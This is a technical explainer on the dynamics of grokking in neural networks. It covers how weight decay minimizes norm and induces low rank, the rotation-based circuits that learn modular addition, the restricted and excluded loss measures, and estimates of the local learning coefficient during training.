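$$(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2=\tfrac12\bigl[(s-2)^2+q^2\bigr].$$

It drops from 4 to about 2 while the model fits its example, then halves roughly every 17 time units at $\lambda=0.01$. Nothing sudden happens in this model, and the delay arises only because a slow exponential follows a fast one.

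The slide lowers the test loss only because addition gives both inputs equal weight. If the correct rule had been "double the second number", the weights (0, 2) would have been perfect, and weight decay would have raised the test loss from about 0 to about 2. Boursier and colleagues likewise caution that their general theorem describes where the weights go but does not by itself imply a lower test loss.

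### Norm minimization on the zero-loss set

Musat generalizes the example to networks with $d$ weights that fit $k$ training examples, each with $m$ outputs. The result assumes squared error, a network function that is smooth in its weights, $d\ge km$, gradient flow, and training that starts from a perfect fit. In the limit of small $\lambda$, training reduces the norm of the weights (the square root of their sum of squares) while keeping them on the zero-loss set.

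The proof first shows that the weights stay near the zero-loss set. Gradient flow never increases the training loss plus the penalty. At a perfect fit $w(0)$ this total is $\lambda\|w(0)\|^2$, so the training loss can never exceed that amount, and the norm can't grow beyond its starting value. Within that bounded region, all weights at a given distance from the zero-loss set have at least some positive minimum loss, so gradient flow can't reach them if $\lambda$ is small enough.

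Next comes the direction of the loss gradient. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $km$ training outputs with respect to the weights. It has full rank when small changes to the weights can adjust all $km$ outputs independently. On the zero-loss set, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is $2J^{\mathsf T}J$. A direction $v$ along the set changes no training output, so $Jv=0$. After a small displacement $x$ away from the set, the gradient is approximately $2J^{\mathsf T}Jx$, and

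$$v^{\mathsf T}\,(2J^{\mathsf T}Jx)=2\,(Jv)^{\mathsf T}Jx=0.$$

If $J$ has full rank, the loss gradient's size is proportional to the distance from the set, while its component along the set is at most proportional to the distance squared. Weight decay holds the network at a distance of order $\lambda$ from the set. At that distance, the loss gradient contributes motion of order $\lambda^2$ along the set and weight decay contributes motion of order $\lambda$, so weight decay dominates the motion along the set when $\lambda$ is small.

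Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward zero, and the loss cancels the part of this pull that would move them off the zero-loss set. The remaining part points in the direction along the set that reduces the norm fastest. The two-weight model can't test this, because the norm can decrease in only one direction along its zero-loss line. Musat therefore trained a three-weight model on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, where the zero-loss set is a plane. From four different starting points, the weights reached the plane and then moved directly toward (1, 1, 1).

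In a harder test, Musat trained five small ReLU networks to add numbers modulo 11, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 11. At each training step, he found a nearby point with almost no loss by running gradient descent without weight decay, computed the flat directions there, and projected weight decay's pull toward zero onto them. The cosine similarity between this predicted direction and the network's actual movement was highest while the networks were generalizing. This supports the theory at the stage it is meant to explain, even though ReLU networks violate its smoothness assumption.

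Musat also ran a simulation in which the training loss was exactly zero throughout. The network had 512 hidden units and learned addition modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. At every step, Musat set the second layer to the smallest weights that fitted the training data exactly, and directly updated only the first layer, in the direction that reduced the combined squared norm of both layers. Over five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. Reducing the norm was therefore enough to produce delayed generalization in this network.

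### A concurrent proof, and the limits of the account

Boursier and colleagues independently reached a similar result that covers the whole of training. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path with weight decay approaches the path without it as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Over times of order $1/\lambda$, it approaches the path of steepest norm reduction within the set of points where the loss gradient vanishes. The loss on that set can be positive, so the theorem also applies to a network stuck at a constant positive training loss.

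Their proof requires the set to be a smooth surface of local minima, with every nonzero curvature above some positive constant. The 2×2 network in the previous section doesn't meet this condition where its matrices lose rank. The slow phase may not reach the smallest-norm solution overall, because it can end wherever small movements along the surface no longer reduce the norm to first order. Neither proof covers classification with cross-entropy loss, where the loss can keep falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero at finite weights.

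Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves linear models exactly, including models trained with momentum, a method that carries part of each step over into the next. Kim divides the flat directions of the training loss into those that change outputs on new inputs and those that change no output anywhere. Only motion in directions that change outputs on new inputs affects the test loss. For step size $\eta$, momentum $\beta_m$ and penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, shrinking this part of the weights from size $a$ to size $b$ takes about

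$$\frac{1-\beta_m}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{a}{b}\ \text{ steps.}$$

In Musat's model, the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting difference. Starting from (−2, 2) instead of (−1, 1) doubles the difference and adds one halving time, or 35 time units at $\lambda=0.01$. In a network learning modular addition, Kim found that the delay grew as $(1-\beta_m)/(\eta\lambda)$ to the power 1.01; the predicted power was 1.

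Other measurements also show that the speed of the slide can change while its endpoint barely moves. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, at a weight decay of 3, a tenfold range of learning rates changed the time to generalization sevenfold, while the norm at that moment stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. At a weight decay of 0.3 the norm was about 63, so there is no single norm that a network has to reach to generalize.

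Networks can also generalize late without their norm shrinking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm grew steadily. Boursier and colleagues accept that this happens in classification, but know of no regression case. Kim excludes from the theory both grokking without weight decay and the abrupt jump in test accuracy, which does not follow from a smoothly falling loss.

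### How a squared penalty lowers rank

In a network with consecutive linear layers, reducing the norm of the weights can simplify the matrix that the layers compute together. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum.

Take two weights $a$ and $b$ that act only through their product. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2\ge0$,

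$$\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)\;\ge\;|ab|,$$

with equality when $|a|=|b|$. The cheapest way to produce a product $p$ therefore costs $|p|$, not $p^2$. A penalty on $p^2$ pulls more and more weakly as $p$ shrinks, while a penalty on $|p|$ pulls with constant strength and can bring small values all the way to zero. For matrices, the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ with $AB^{\mathsf T}=M$ is the nuclear norm of $M$.

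Suppose training fixes three entries of a 2×2 matrix and leaves the fourth free:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|M\|_*=\sqrt{3+x^2+2|x-1|}.$$

Every $x$ gives zero training loss. If the weights are the four entries themselves, weight decay shrinks $x$ to 0, and the matrix has rank two. If the weights are the entries of two 2×2 factors, the smallest-norm solution has $x=1$, and the matrix has rank one. The same data and penalty lead to different predictions for the missing entry because one model has two layers. Weight decay on the factors doesn't always favor low rank, though. If training fixes only the two diagonal entries at 1, setting both others to 0 gives rank two and setting both to 1 gives rank one, but both matrices have a nuclear norm of 2.

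In a larger version, Boursier and colleagues generated a 20×20 matrix of rank 3, showed the model half the entries, and trained two factors whose product could have a rank of up to 10. The training loss quickly dropped almost to zero. At about time 100, all but three of the product's singular values began to decay toward zero, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the original matrix. Their theorem doesn't fully cover this experiment because it requires the solutions to form a smooth surface, which they could prove only after excluding degenerate points.

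### Low rank in attention layers

In the basic design, each attention head contains two such products, one of its key and query matrices and one of its value and output matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that each local minimum of a loss with a squared penalty on two factors is also a local minimum of the same loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, among matrices of the ranks that the factors allow.

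They also showed that the equivalence sets in before training converges. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$, the loss changes $A^{\mathsf T}A$ and $B^{\mathsf T}B$ by the same amount, so under gradient flow their difference obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(A^{\mathsf T}A-B^{\mathsf T}B\bigr)=-2\lambda\bigl(A^{\mathsf T}A-B^{\mathsf T}B\bigr).$$

When the difference vanishes, the squared penalty equals the nuclear norm. Pressure toward low rank can therefore build up while the training loss is still falling. In the pretrained language model Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, the two penalties were almost equal across heads and layers. This is consistent with such pressure but does not show how much it lowered the rank.

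Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million weights and varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. Rank, measured as the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total, fell as weight decay rose. With weight decay in the other layers fixed at 0.1, raising it in attention from 0 to 0.1 lowered test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) only from 11.72 to 11.67, a change of about 0.004 in the loss. So models with nearly equal test loss had attention matrices of different rank. But these were separate training runs, so they do not show one network losing rank at constant loss.

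Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, also found that rank fell as weight decay rose in larger models, with 1 billion weights. But the common setting of 0.1 left the attention matrices near full rank. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key-query product and barely affected that of the value-output product. Training a language model with weight decay therefore doesn't guarantee low rank.

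Han and colleagues also found that, in a longer training run, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the resulting model did noticeably better after further training on reasoning tasks. They suggest lower rank as one possible reason, and representations that a linear classifier can separate more easily as another.

Normalization can remove the pressure altogether. Some models rescale queries and keys to a fixed size, so multiplying a query or key matrix by a positive number doesn't change the output. In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) points out that once the loss gradient has vanished, ordinary weight decay only rescales these matrices in this way, shrinking all their singular values by the same factor. In Li's modular addition experiment, the effective rank stayed near 25 under ordinary decay but fell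 from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps under a decay based on the nuclear norm, and the network with nuclear-norm decay generalized sooner. The paper is a preliminary draft without repeated runs, and Li does not claim to have shown that the lower rank caused the generalization.

In regression networks, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found that only the strongest of four weight-decay settings aligned the layers' weights with their features, a pattern that implies low rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applied a nuclear-norm penalty directly to the weight matrices of language models with 124 to 500 million weights. At matched validation loss, low-rank compression worked better on these models than on models trained with ordinary weight decay.

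The equivalence with the nuclear norm also weakens for a Bayesian learner, which accounts for all the factor pairs that give a product, not only the pair with the smallest weight-decay penalty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) shows that a Gaussian prior on the key and query matrices acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on large singular values of their product, but like an ordinary squared penalty on small ones.

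### Why the exact LLC can miss the whole slide

Musat's theorem has a consequence for the LLC, which is inferred here and is not a published result. The argument uses the training loss where the LLC's definition uses the population loss.

At a perfect fit where $J$ has full rank, the $km$ output errors $u_1,\dots,u_{km}$ can serve as local coordinates, together with $d-km$ others. The training loss is then exactly

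$$u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_{km}^2.$$

The loss is quadratic in $km$ coordinates and doesn't depend on the rest, so the LLC is $km/2$. If $J$ has full rank everywhere on the zero-loss set, the LLC is $km/2$ at every point in that set, whatever function or mechanism the weights implement.

Musat proves this for almost every data set. For fixed inputs, weights at which $J$ lacks full rank are a problem only if the targets equal the outputs those weights produce. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, implies that the set of all such outputs has zero volume in the space of possible targets.

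In the addition model, $km=1$, so the LLC is 1/2 at both (0, 2) and (1, 1). The curvature across the line is also the same at both points, so LLC estimates made with the same sampler settings can't distinguish them either.

The matrix with three known entries is a stronger case because weight decay also changes its rank. Each entry is $M_{ij}=a_i\cdot b_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are rows of the two factors. The known entries are all 1, so no row can be zero. Among the known entries, $b_2$ affects only $M_{12}$ and $a_2$ affects only $M_{21}$. Changes to these rows can cancel any side effects of adjusting $M_{11}$, so all three entries can be adjusted independently. The exact LLC is therefore 3/2 at every solution, whether its rank is one or two. But the curvatures depend on the size of the weights, so an LLC estimate could still fall as weight decay shrinks the weights.

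The argument holds for almost every choice of targets, but targets generated by a rule can be exceptions. Suppose the 2×2 network of the previous section trains on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target (0, 0). Its training loss is $\|BA\|^2$, and $km/2=2$. The LLC is 2 where one of $A$ and $B$ is zero and the other is invertible, but it is 3/2 where both have rank one. Almost any change to the targets, however small, makes the target matrix invertible. Then $A$ and $B$ are invertible at every solution, and the LLC is 2 at all of them.

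Even in this exceptional case, weight decay may not change the exact LLC. If $A=0$ and $B$ is invertible at the start, weight decay shrinks $B$ exponentially toward zero. The LLC would be 3/2 if $B$ reached zero, but $B$ remains invertible at every finite time, so the LLC stays at 2.

A population loss is an exception for a different reason. It averages over unlimited examples, so $km$ is no longer the number of its constraints. For random sums, the population loss is $(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2$, and its LLC at (1, 1) is 1. The point (0, 2) is not a minimum of this loss. With weak localization, samples started there would move downhill toward (1, 1), giving an LLC estimate of about $1-2n\beta$, which is negative for any sizeable $n\beta$. If the population contained only sums of equal numbers, both points would again fit perfectly, each with an LLC of 1/2.

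## Modular addition: building a general circuit and removing the memorized one

In the best-studied case of grokking, researchers have worked out the network's final algorithm in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, the attention-based architecture used in language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. It has four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. For each pair of numbers, it outputs 113 scores, called logits, one per possible answer. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability.

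The training set holds 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network is trained with a weight decay of 1 using AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step uses all the training pairs, so an epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step and there is no SGD noise. Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%.

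### Addition by rotation

The trained network represents numbers as angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits on a circle at angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding $b$ rotates the point by a further $w_kb$. Adding 113 rotates it by a whole number of turns, so sums that differ by 113 land on the same point, and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

The network first looks up the sine and cosine of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, which its embedding matrix stores for every number. It then combines them by the addition formulas:

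$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(w_k(a+b)) &= \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),\\
\sin(w_k(a+b)) &= \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).
\end{aligned}$$

This step needs products, which attention can compute because a head multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency. The ReLU units approximate the remaining products, and 433 of the 512 units are close to quadratic expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

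Finally, each candidate answer $c$ gets a logit close to a weighted sum of the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output weights hold the sine and cosine of $w_kc$ for every answer. The network multiplies these by the sine and cosine from the previous step and adds the two products to get each wave. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. But it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, and with equal weights its total over all five frequencies is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

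Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Keeping only the key waves in the logits cut the test loss by 70%, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. Removing the ten directions through which the last layer reads the key waves raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. Four other training runs learned the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

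### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the final algorithm is known, researchers can look for its parts earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues write the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. For the restricted loss, they measure the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. For the excluded loss, they delete only those key waves and measure the loss on the training pairs. A memorized solution should spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect it.

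An invented example shows how these measures can move while the training loss stands still. Suppose that on every training pair a memorized part raises the right answer's logit by $m$ and a general part raises it by $g$, while all other logits stay at zero. The training loss is then

$$\log\bigl(1+112\,e^{-(m+g)}\bigr),$$

which depends only on the sum. Without the general part the loss depends on $m$ alone, and without the memorized part it depends on $g$ alone.

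| Memorized part $m$ | General part $g$ | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0007 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0007 | 1.88 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 |

On a test pair, the memorized part pushes the network toward an arbitrary answer, and the network answers incorrectly until the general part outweighs the memorized part. A working general circuit can therefore exist before test accuracy improves.

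Both measures use only the network's outputs, so they can detect a change in the function the network computes that doesn't show in the average loss, but not a change in mechanism that leaves the logits the same. They also require the key frequencies, which come from the finished network, whereas an LLC estimate requires no knowledge of the algorithm. As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues mention computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value.

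### Three phases

In the main training run, these measures divide grokking as follows:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

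Accounts of grokking often pass over the middle row, but the network builds the circuit that will solve the task during these 8,000 epochs, while both the training loss and the test loss look flat. "Flat" here describes the curves by eye. Nanda and colleagues give no numerical margin, and elsewhere they call training performance in this phase only "somewhat constant." Cleanup is hidden only from the training loss and is visible in the test loss.

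The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so the training loss plus a weight penalty would visibly fall in both phases. During cleanup, the embedding and output weights also concentrate quickly on a few frequencies.

The phase names can mislead because the network starts relying less on the memorized part for training pairs before cleanup, as the rise in excluded loss during circuit formation shows. By the time cleanup starts, the general circuit contributes much of the network's performance on those pairs, and what remains of the memorized part mainly worsens the answers to test pairs. Memorization ended around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the timing of the later phases varied.

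### Why weight decay removes the memorized circuit

Musat's result on norm minimization suggests an answer, but it assumes squared error, and this network trains on cross-entropy. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce cross-entropy, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights that produce them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that these opposing pressures favor the most efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the largest logits for a given weight norm.

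They illustrate the idea with a model that adds the outputs of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorized, at adjustable strengths $w_G$ and $w_M$. Running a table at strength $w$ takes a weight norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is the norm it needs at full strength. The exponent comes from ReLU networks with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. If the training data require $w_G+w_M=1$, the cheapest combination minimizes

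$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

If the memorized table needs twice the norm of the general one, then with $\kappa=1$ the minimum is at $w_G=0.8$ and $w_M=0.2$, so the memorized table shrinks but remains. With $\kappa=2$, the penalty is linear in the strengths, and the minimum is at $w_M=0$. Weight decay on two factors can bring a singular value to zero through the same effect. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in their model.

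In their simulations, grokking required the general table to be both more efficient and slower to learn. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss, and when the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. Their account leaves open why general circuits take longer to develop in real networks.

The theory predicts that a memorizing circuit needs more norm as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example, while a general circuit does not, because it already handles new examples. Below some critical training set size, memorization should therefore need less norm than the general circuit. Varma and colleagues tested the first prediction on modular addition with two sets of one-layer transformers. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed more norm to reach a given logit as the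 data set grew, while networks that used almost only the trigonometric circuit did not. Both kinds varied considerably between runs, and in extreme cases a memorizing network could need less norm than one using the trigonometric circuit.

The critical size also implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the full addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. When this part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, an effect they call ungrokking. According to the theory, the critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the circuits and not on the strength of weight decay. As expected, the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

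Ungrokking shows that a difference in efficiency can change which circuit a network uses even when the network has no errors to correct. The smaller training set contained no new examples, and the network already answered all of it correctly. Weight decay still replaced the correct general circuit with a memorizing one, because the memorizing one could now fit the training set with smaller weights.

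The evidence for the other new behavior, semi-grokking, is weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end with a mixture of both and moderate test accuracy. Varma and colleagues found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it, and they suspect that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

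*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides more recent support by comparing learning rules on modular addition. Ordinary backpropagation led to grokking. Feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random connections, and sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, both fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Across nine configurations with three runs each, the amount of weight left at the end of training in directions that don't affect the training outputs completely separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't. This fits the idea that a network generalizes once weight decay has removed the weight in those directions, although a measurement at the end of training can't show which happened first.

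Weight decay can also remove too much. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decays. Some memorized and never generalized, some grokked, and some lost the training accuracy they had reached. In the example runs of these outcomes, weight decay was about 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.001, respectively.

### The same algorithm on other groups

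Modular addition might just happen to have an algorithm that is easy to recognize. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) therefore trained networks on seven finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements. One example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

The networks represent each element $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, and multiplying these matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The logit for answer $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are 2×2 rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same expression as before.

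Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases for the rearrangements of five objects, but described them as partially overlapping. Unlike in modular addition, the excluded loss kept rising during cleanup. One simple component of the general algorithm appeared around epoch 250, and the main one only around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, the network grokked in two stages, as it learned different components at different times.

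The match was less close in transformers trained on modular addition, where keeping only the identified components raised the average loss from $2.7\times10^{-7}$ to 0.02. The rest of the computation therefore still helped reduce the loss in those networks. Networks also learned different matrices from run to run, even with the same data and architecture.

### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they removed weight decay without replacing it. The excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights could not. As the previous section mentioned, other researchers have seen networks grok with no explicit regularization. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their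 explanation.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace the usual failure to rounding errors. After a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by multiplying all its logits by a growing factor, which changes none of its answers. They found that the gradient aligns strongly with the direction that scales the logits this way. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves 1. Once the right answer's logit leads each of the others by about 16, rounding removes their exponentials from the softmax sum. The computed loss for that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's logit. When this happens to enough examples, learning stops.

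Prieto and colleagues tested this in several ways. Higher numerical precision postponed the failure and let test accuracy rise further. Setting the right answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalization in much the same way as the rounding errors did. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0,\end{cases}$$

which grows much more slowly. With this change, networks with two hidden layers grokked addition modulo 113 without regularization, in a setting where the ordinary softmax left them at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially as they did so. Removing the part of the gradient that merely scales the logits eliminated the delay as well.

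On this view, weight decay helps at least partly by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. The experiments are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which concerns how large a logit a circuit produces for its norm, not whether the total norm falls. Varma and colleagues had earlier suggested that gradient descent has its own bias toward efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. For some classes of networks, theory predicts that long training without regularization favors a larger lead for the right answer per unit of norm. That bias would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking without always preventing it. But the suggestion remains a conjecture for these networks, and a rise in test accuracy does not show whether the memorized part has disappeared or the general part has outgrown it.

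### How separate is cleanup?

Researchers can tell these two outcomes apart by including incorrect answers in the training data. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. A network can reproduce the random answers only by memorizing them, so training accuracy measures memorization directly.

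Without regularization, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the correct test set. The memorized and general solutions used different units. Deleting the units with the least periodic weights destroyed accuracy on the corrupted examples but left test accuracy high, while deleting the most periodic units first had the opposite effect. A network can therefore generalize without removing its memorized circuit.

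With strong enough weight decay, the networks first fitted the training set and generalized, then lost the memorized answers. Training accuracy dropped to about 65%, the share of training labels that were correct, and the networks gave the true sums for the corrupted examples. This is direct evidence that weight decay removes a memorizing circuit in a separate step. Training loss rose during this step, however, because the networks could fit the corrupted labels only by memorizing them.

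The division is harder to draw when the labels are clean. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe three stages, but theirs are memorization and then two stages of generalization. In their analysis, frequencies compete within each unit from the start, and the unit's random initial weights determine which one wins. Memorization is a perturbed version of the same competition. Weight decay then prunes the remaining noise and refines the waves at the winning frequencies. On this account, much of the cleanup happens inside units that are already becoming part of the general solution. Doshi and colleagues also found that weight decay converts memorizing units into general ones, so a circuit can be removed without deleting its units.

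A measure that uses no knowledge of the network's algorithm gives some independent support for a late simplification. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, sorted the 250 hidden units of a small network into ten groups. They measured how much information the groups shared and how much was available only from the groups together. Late in training, the shared information rose and the joint information fell while test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, small changes continued after the test loss had converged. Clauw and colleagues interpret both sets of changes as compression, but they did not identify which computations disappeared.

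All of these results come from small networks on artificial tasks. Varma and colleagues would not expect such a clean switch in realistic settings, where many circuits contribute and their efficiencies vary widely. The amount of data also matters. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, and grokking appeared only when they restricted training to 700 examples. A language model that rarely sees the same text twice is closer to the case with new examples at every step, and may have much less memorized material to remove.

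## Measuring the local learning coefficient while a network learns modular addition

An LLC estimate can track grokking without knowledge of the final algorithm, which the restricted and excluded losses require. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) followed the estimate as a network learned to add two numbers modulo 53.

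The network has two layers. Its input is a list of 106 numbers, all 0 except for two 1s that mark $a$ and $b$. Each of 1,024 hidden units adds its weight for $a$ to its weight for $b$ and squares the sum. Since $(x+y)^2 = x^2+y^2+2xy$, squaring supplies the products that the trigonometric addition formulas need. The 53 outputs are weighted sums of the hidden units. Training minimizes the squared error against a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, ignoring any constant offset in each output. The training set holds 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs, or about 1,120.

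Across 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate rises to a peak and then falls. The estimate uses no test pairs, yet it falls while test accuracy climbs and training accuracy stays flat. After both accuracies level off, the estimate keeps falling while the Hessian trace, the sum of the loss's second derivatives, rises.

Accuracy stays flat here, but that is a weaker condition than constant training loss. An answer counts as right when the correct output is the largest, and the squared error can keep shrinking long after that.

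The early rise is also harder to interpret than the fall. Cullen and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30 and the localization strength $\gamma$ to 5. With these values, Cai's formula for a plain slope gives an error of $-180\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient. As the gradient shrinks early in training, this negative error disappears and the estimate rises, even if the degeneracy of the loss stays the same. A shrinking gradient pushes the estimate up, so it can't explain the later fall.

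### Falling estimate, rising trace

The strongest evidence in the study comes from the period after both accuracies level off. While test accuracy is climbing, many properties of the network change together, and the LLC estimate could simply be tracking one of them. Once accuracy has levelled off, the estimate reflects something that neither accuracy curve shows. It also isn't just another measure of average sharpness, because it falls while the trace rises.

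The earlier formula for the estimate in a quadratic loss shows how this can happen. With Cullen and colleagues' sampler settings, its threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is a curvature of 1/6, and directions far below that hardly count. The trace adds up the curvatures themselves, so a few steep directions can dominate it. Here is an invented example with 100 directions:

| Curvatures | Hessian trace | Predicted LLC estimate | Exact LLC |
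|---|---|---|---|
| 100 directions at 1 | 100 | 42.9 | 50 |
| 20 at 10, 80 at 0.01 | 200.8 | 12.1 | 50 |
| 20 at 10, 80 exactly flat | 200 | 9.8 | 10 |

The other two rows have a lower estimate than the first and twice the trace, because their curvature is concentrated in fewer directions. The same change could plausibly explain the late stretch. A slight flattening in every direction can't explain it, since that would lower both measures.

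However, the estimate barely distinguishes the last two rows, even though their exact LLCs are 50 and 10. The trace also has a weakness. Cullen and colleagues point out that positive and negative curvatures cancel in it away from a minimum, so part of a rise in the trace could come from negative curvatures disappearing.

### The formulas don't settle which solution has the lower LLC

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a higher LLC to a generalizing region with a lower one. They derive an LLC formula for each kind of solution, but at the sizes they used, the formulas give the memorizing solution the lower LLC.

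The local learning coefficient (LLC) of the generalizing solution is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the function. With numbers modulo $p$, each hidden unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Each unit contributes $3p-1$ such directions rather than $3p$, because multiplying its incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing ones by $c^2$ leaves the output unchanged. A network with $K$ active units in general position therefore has an LLC of $K(3p-1)/2$.

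For the memorizing solution, they treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values. Only the $pK$ outgoing weights can then vary, which gives an upper bound of $pK/2$ on the local learning coefficient. The bound is exact here because the squares of random sums can span all 2,809 entries of the table, so 1,024 random units are independent.

| Solution | Weights allowed to vary | LLC for $p=53$, $K=1{,}024$ |
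|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | outgoing only | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, all units active | both layers | 80,896 |
| Generalizing, 343 units active | both layers | 27,097 |

By these formulas, the generalizing solution has the lower LLC only if it uses at most 343 of the 1,024 units, or about a third.

Cullen and colleagues allow for such a solution, noting that a special solution may use fewer units, in which case the number of active units replaces $K$. They present the full-width formula as a generic reference rather than a classification of all solutions. But they found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a small solution with idle units added. The proportional growth counts against the number of active units being the same at every width, though a fixed fraction below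 a third would still fit.

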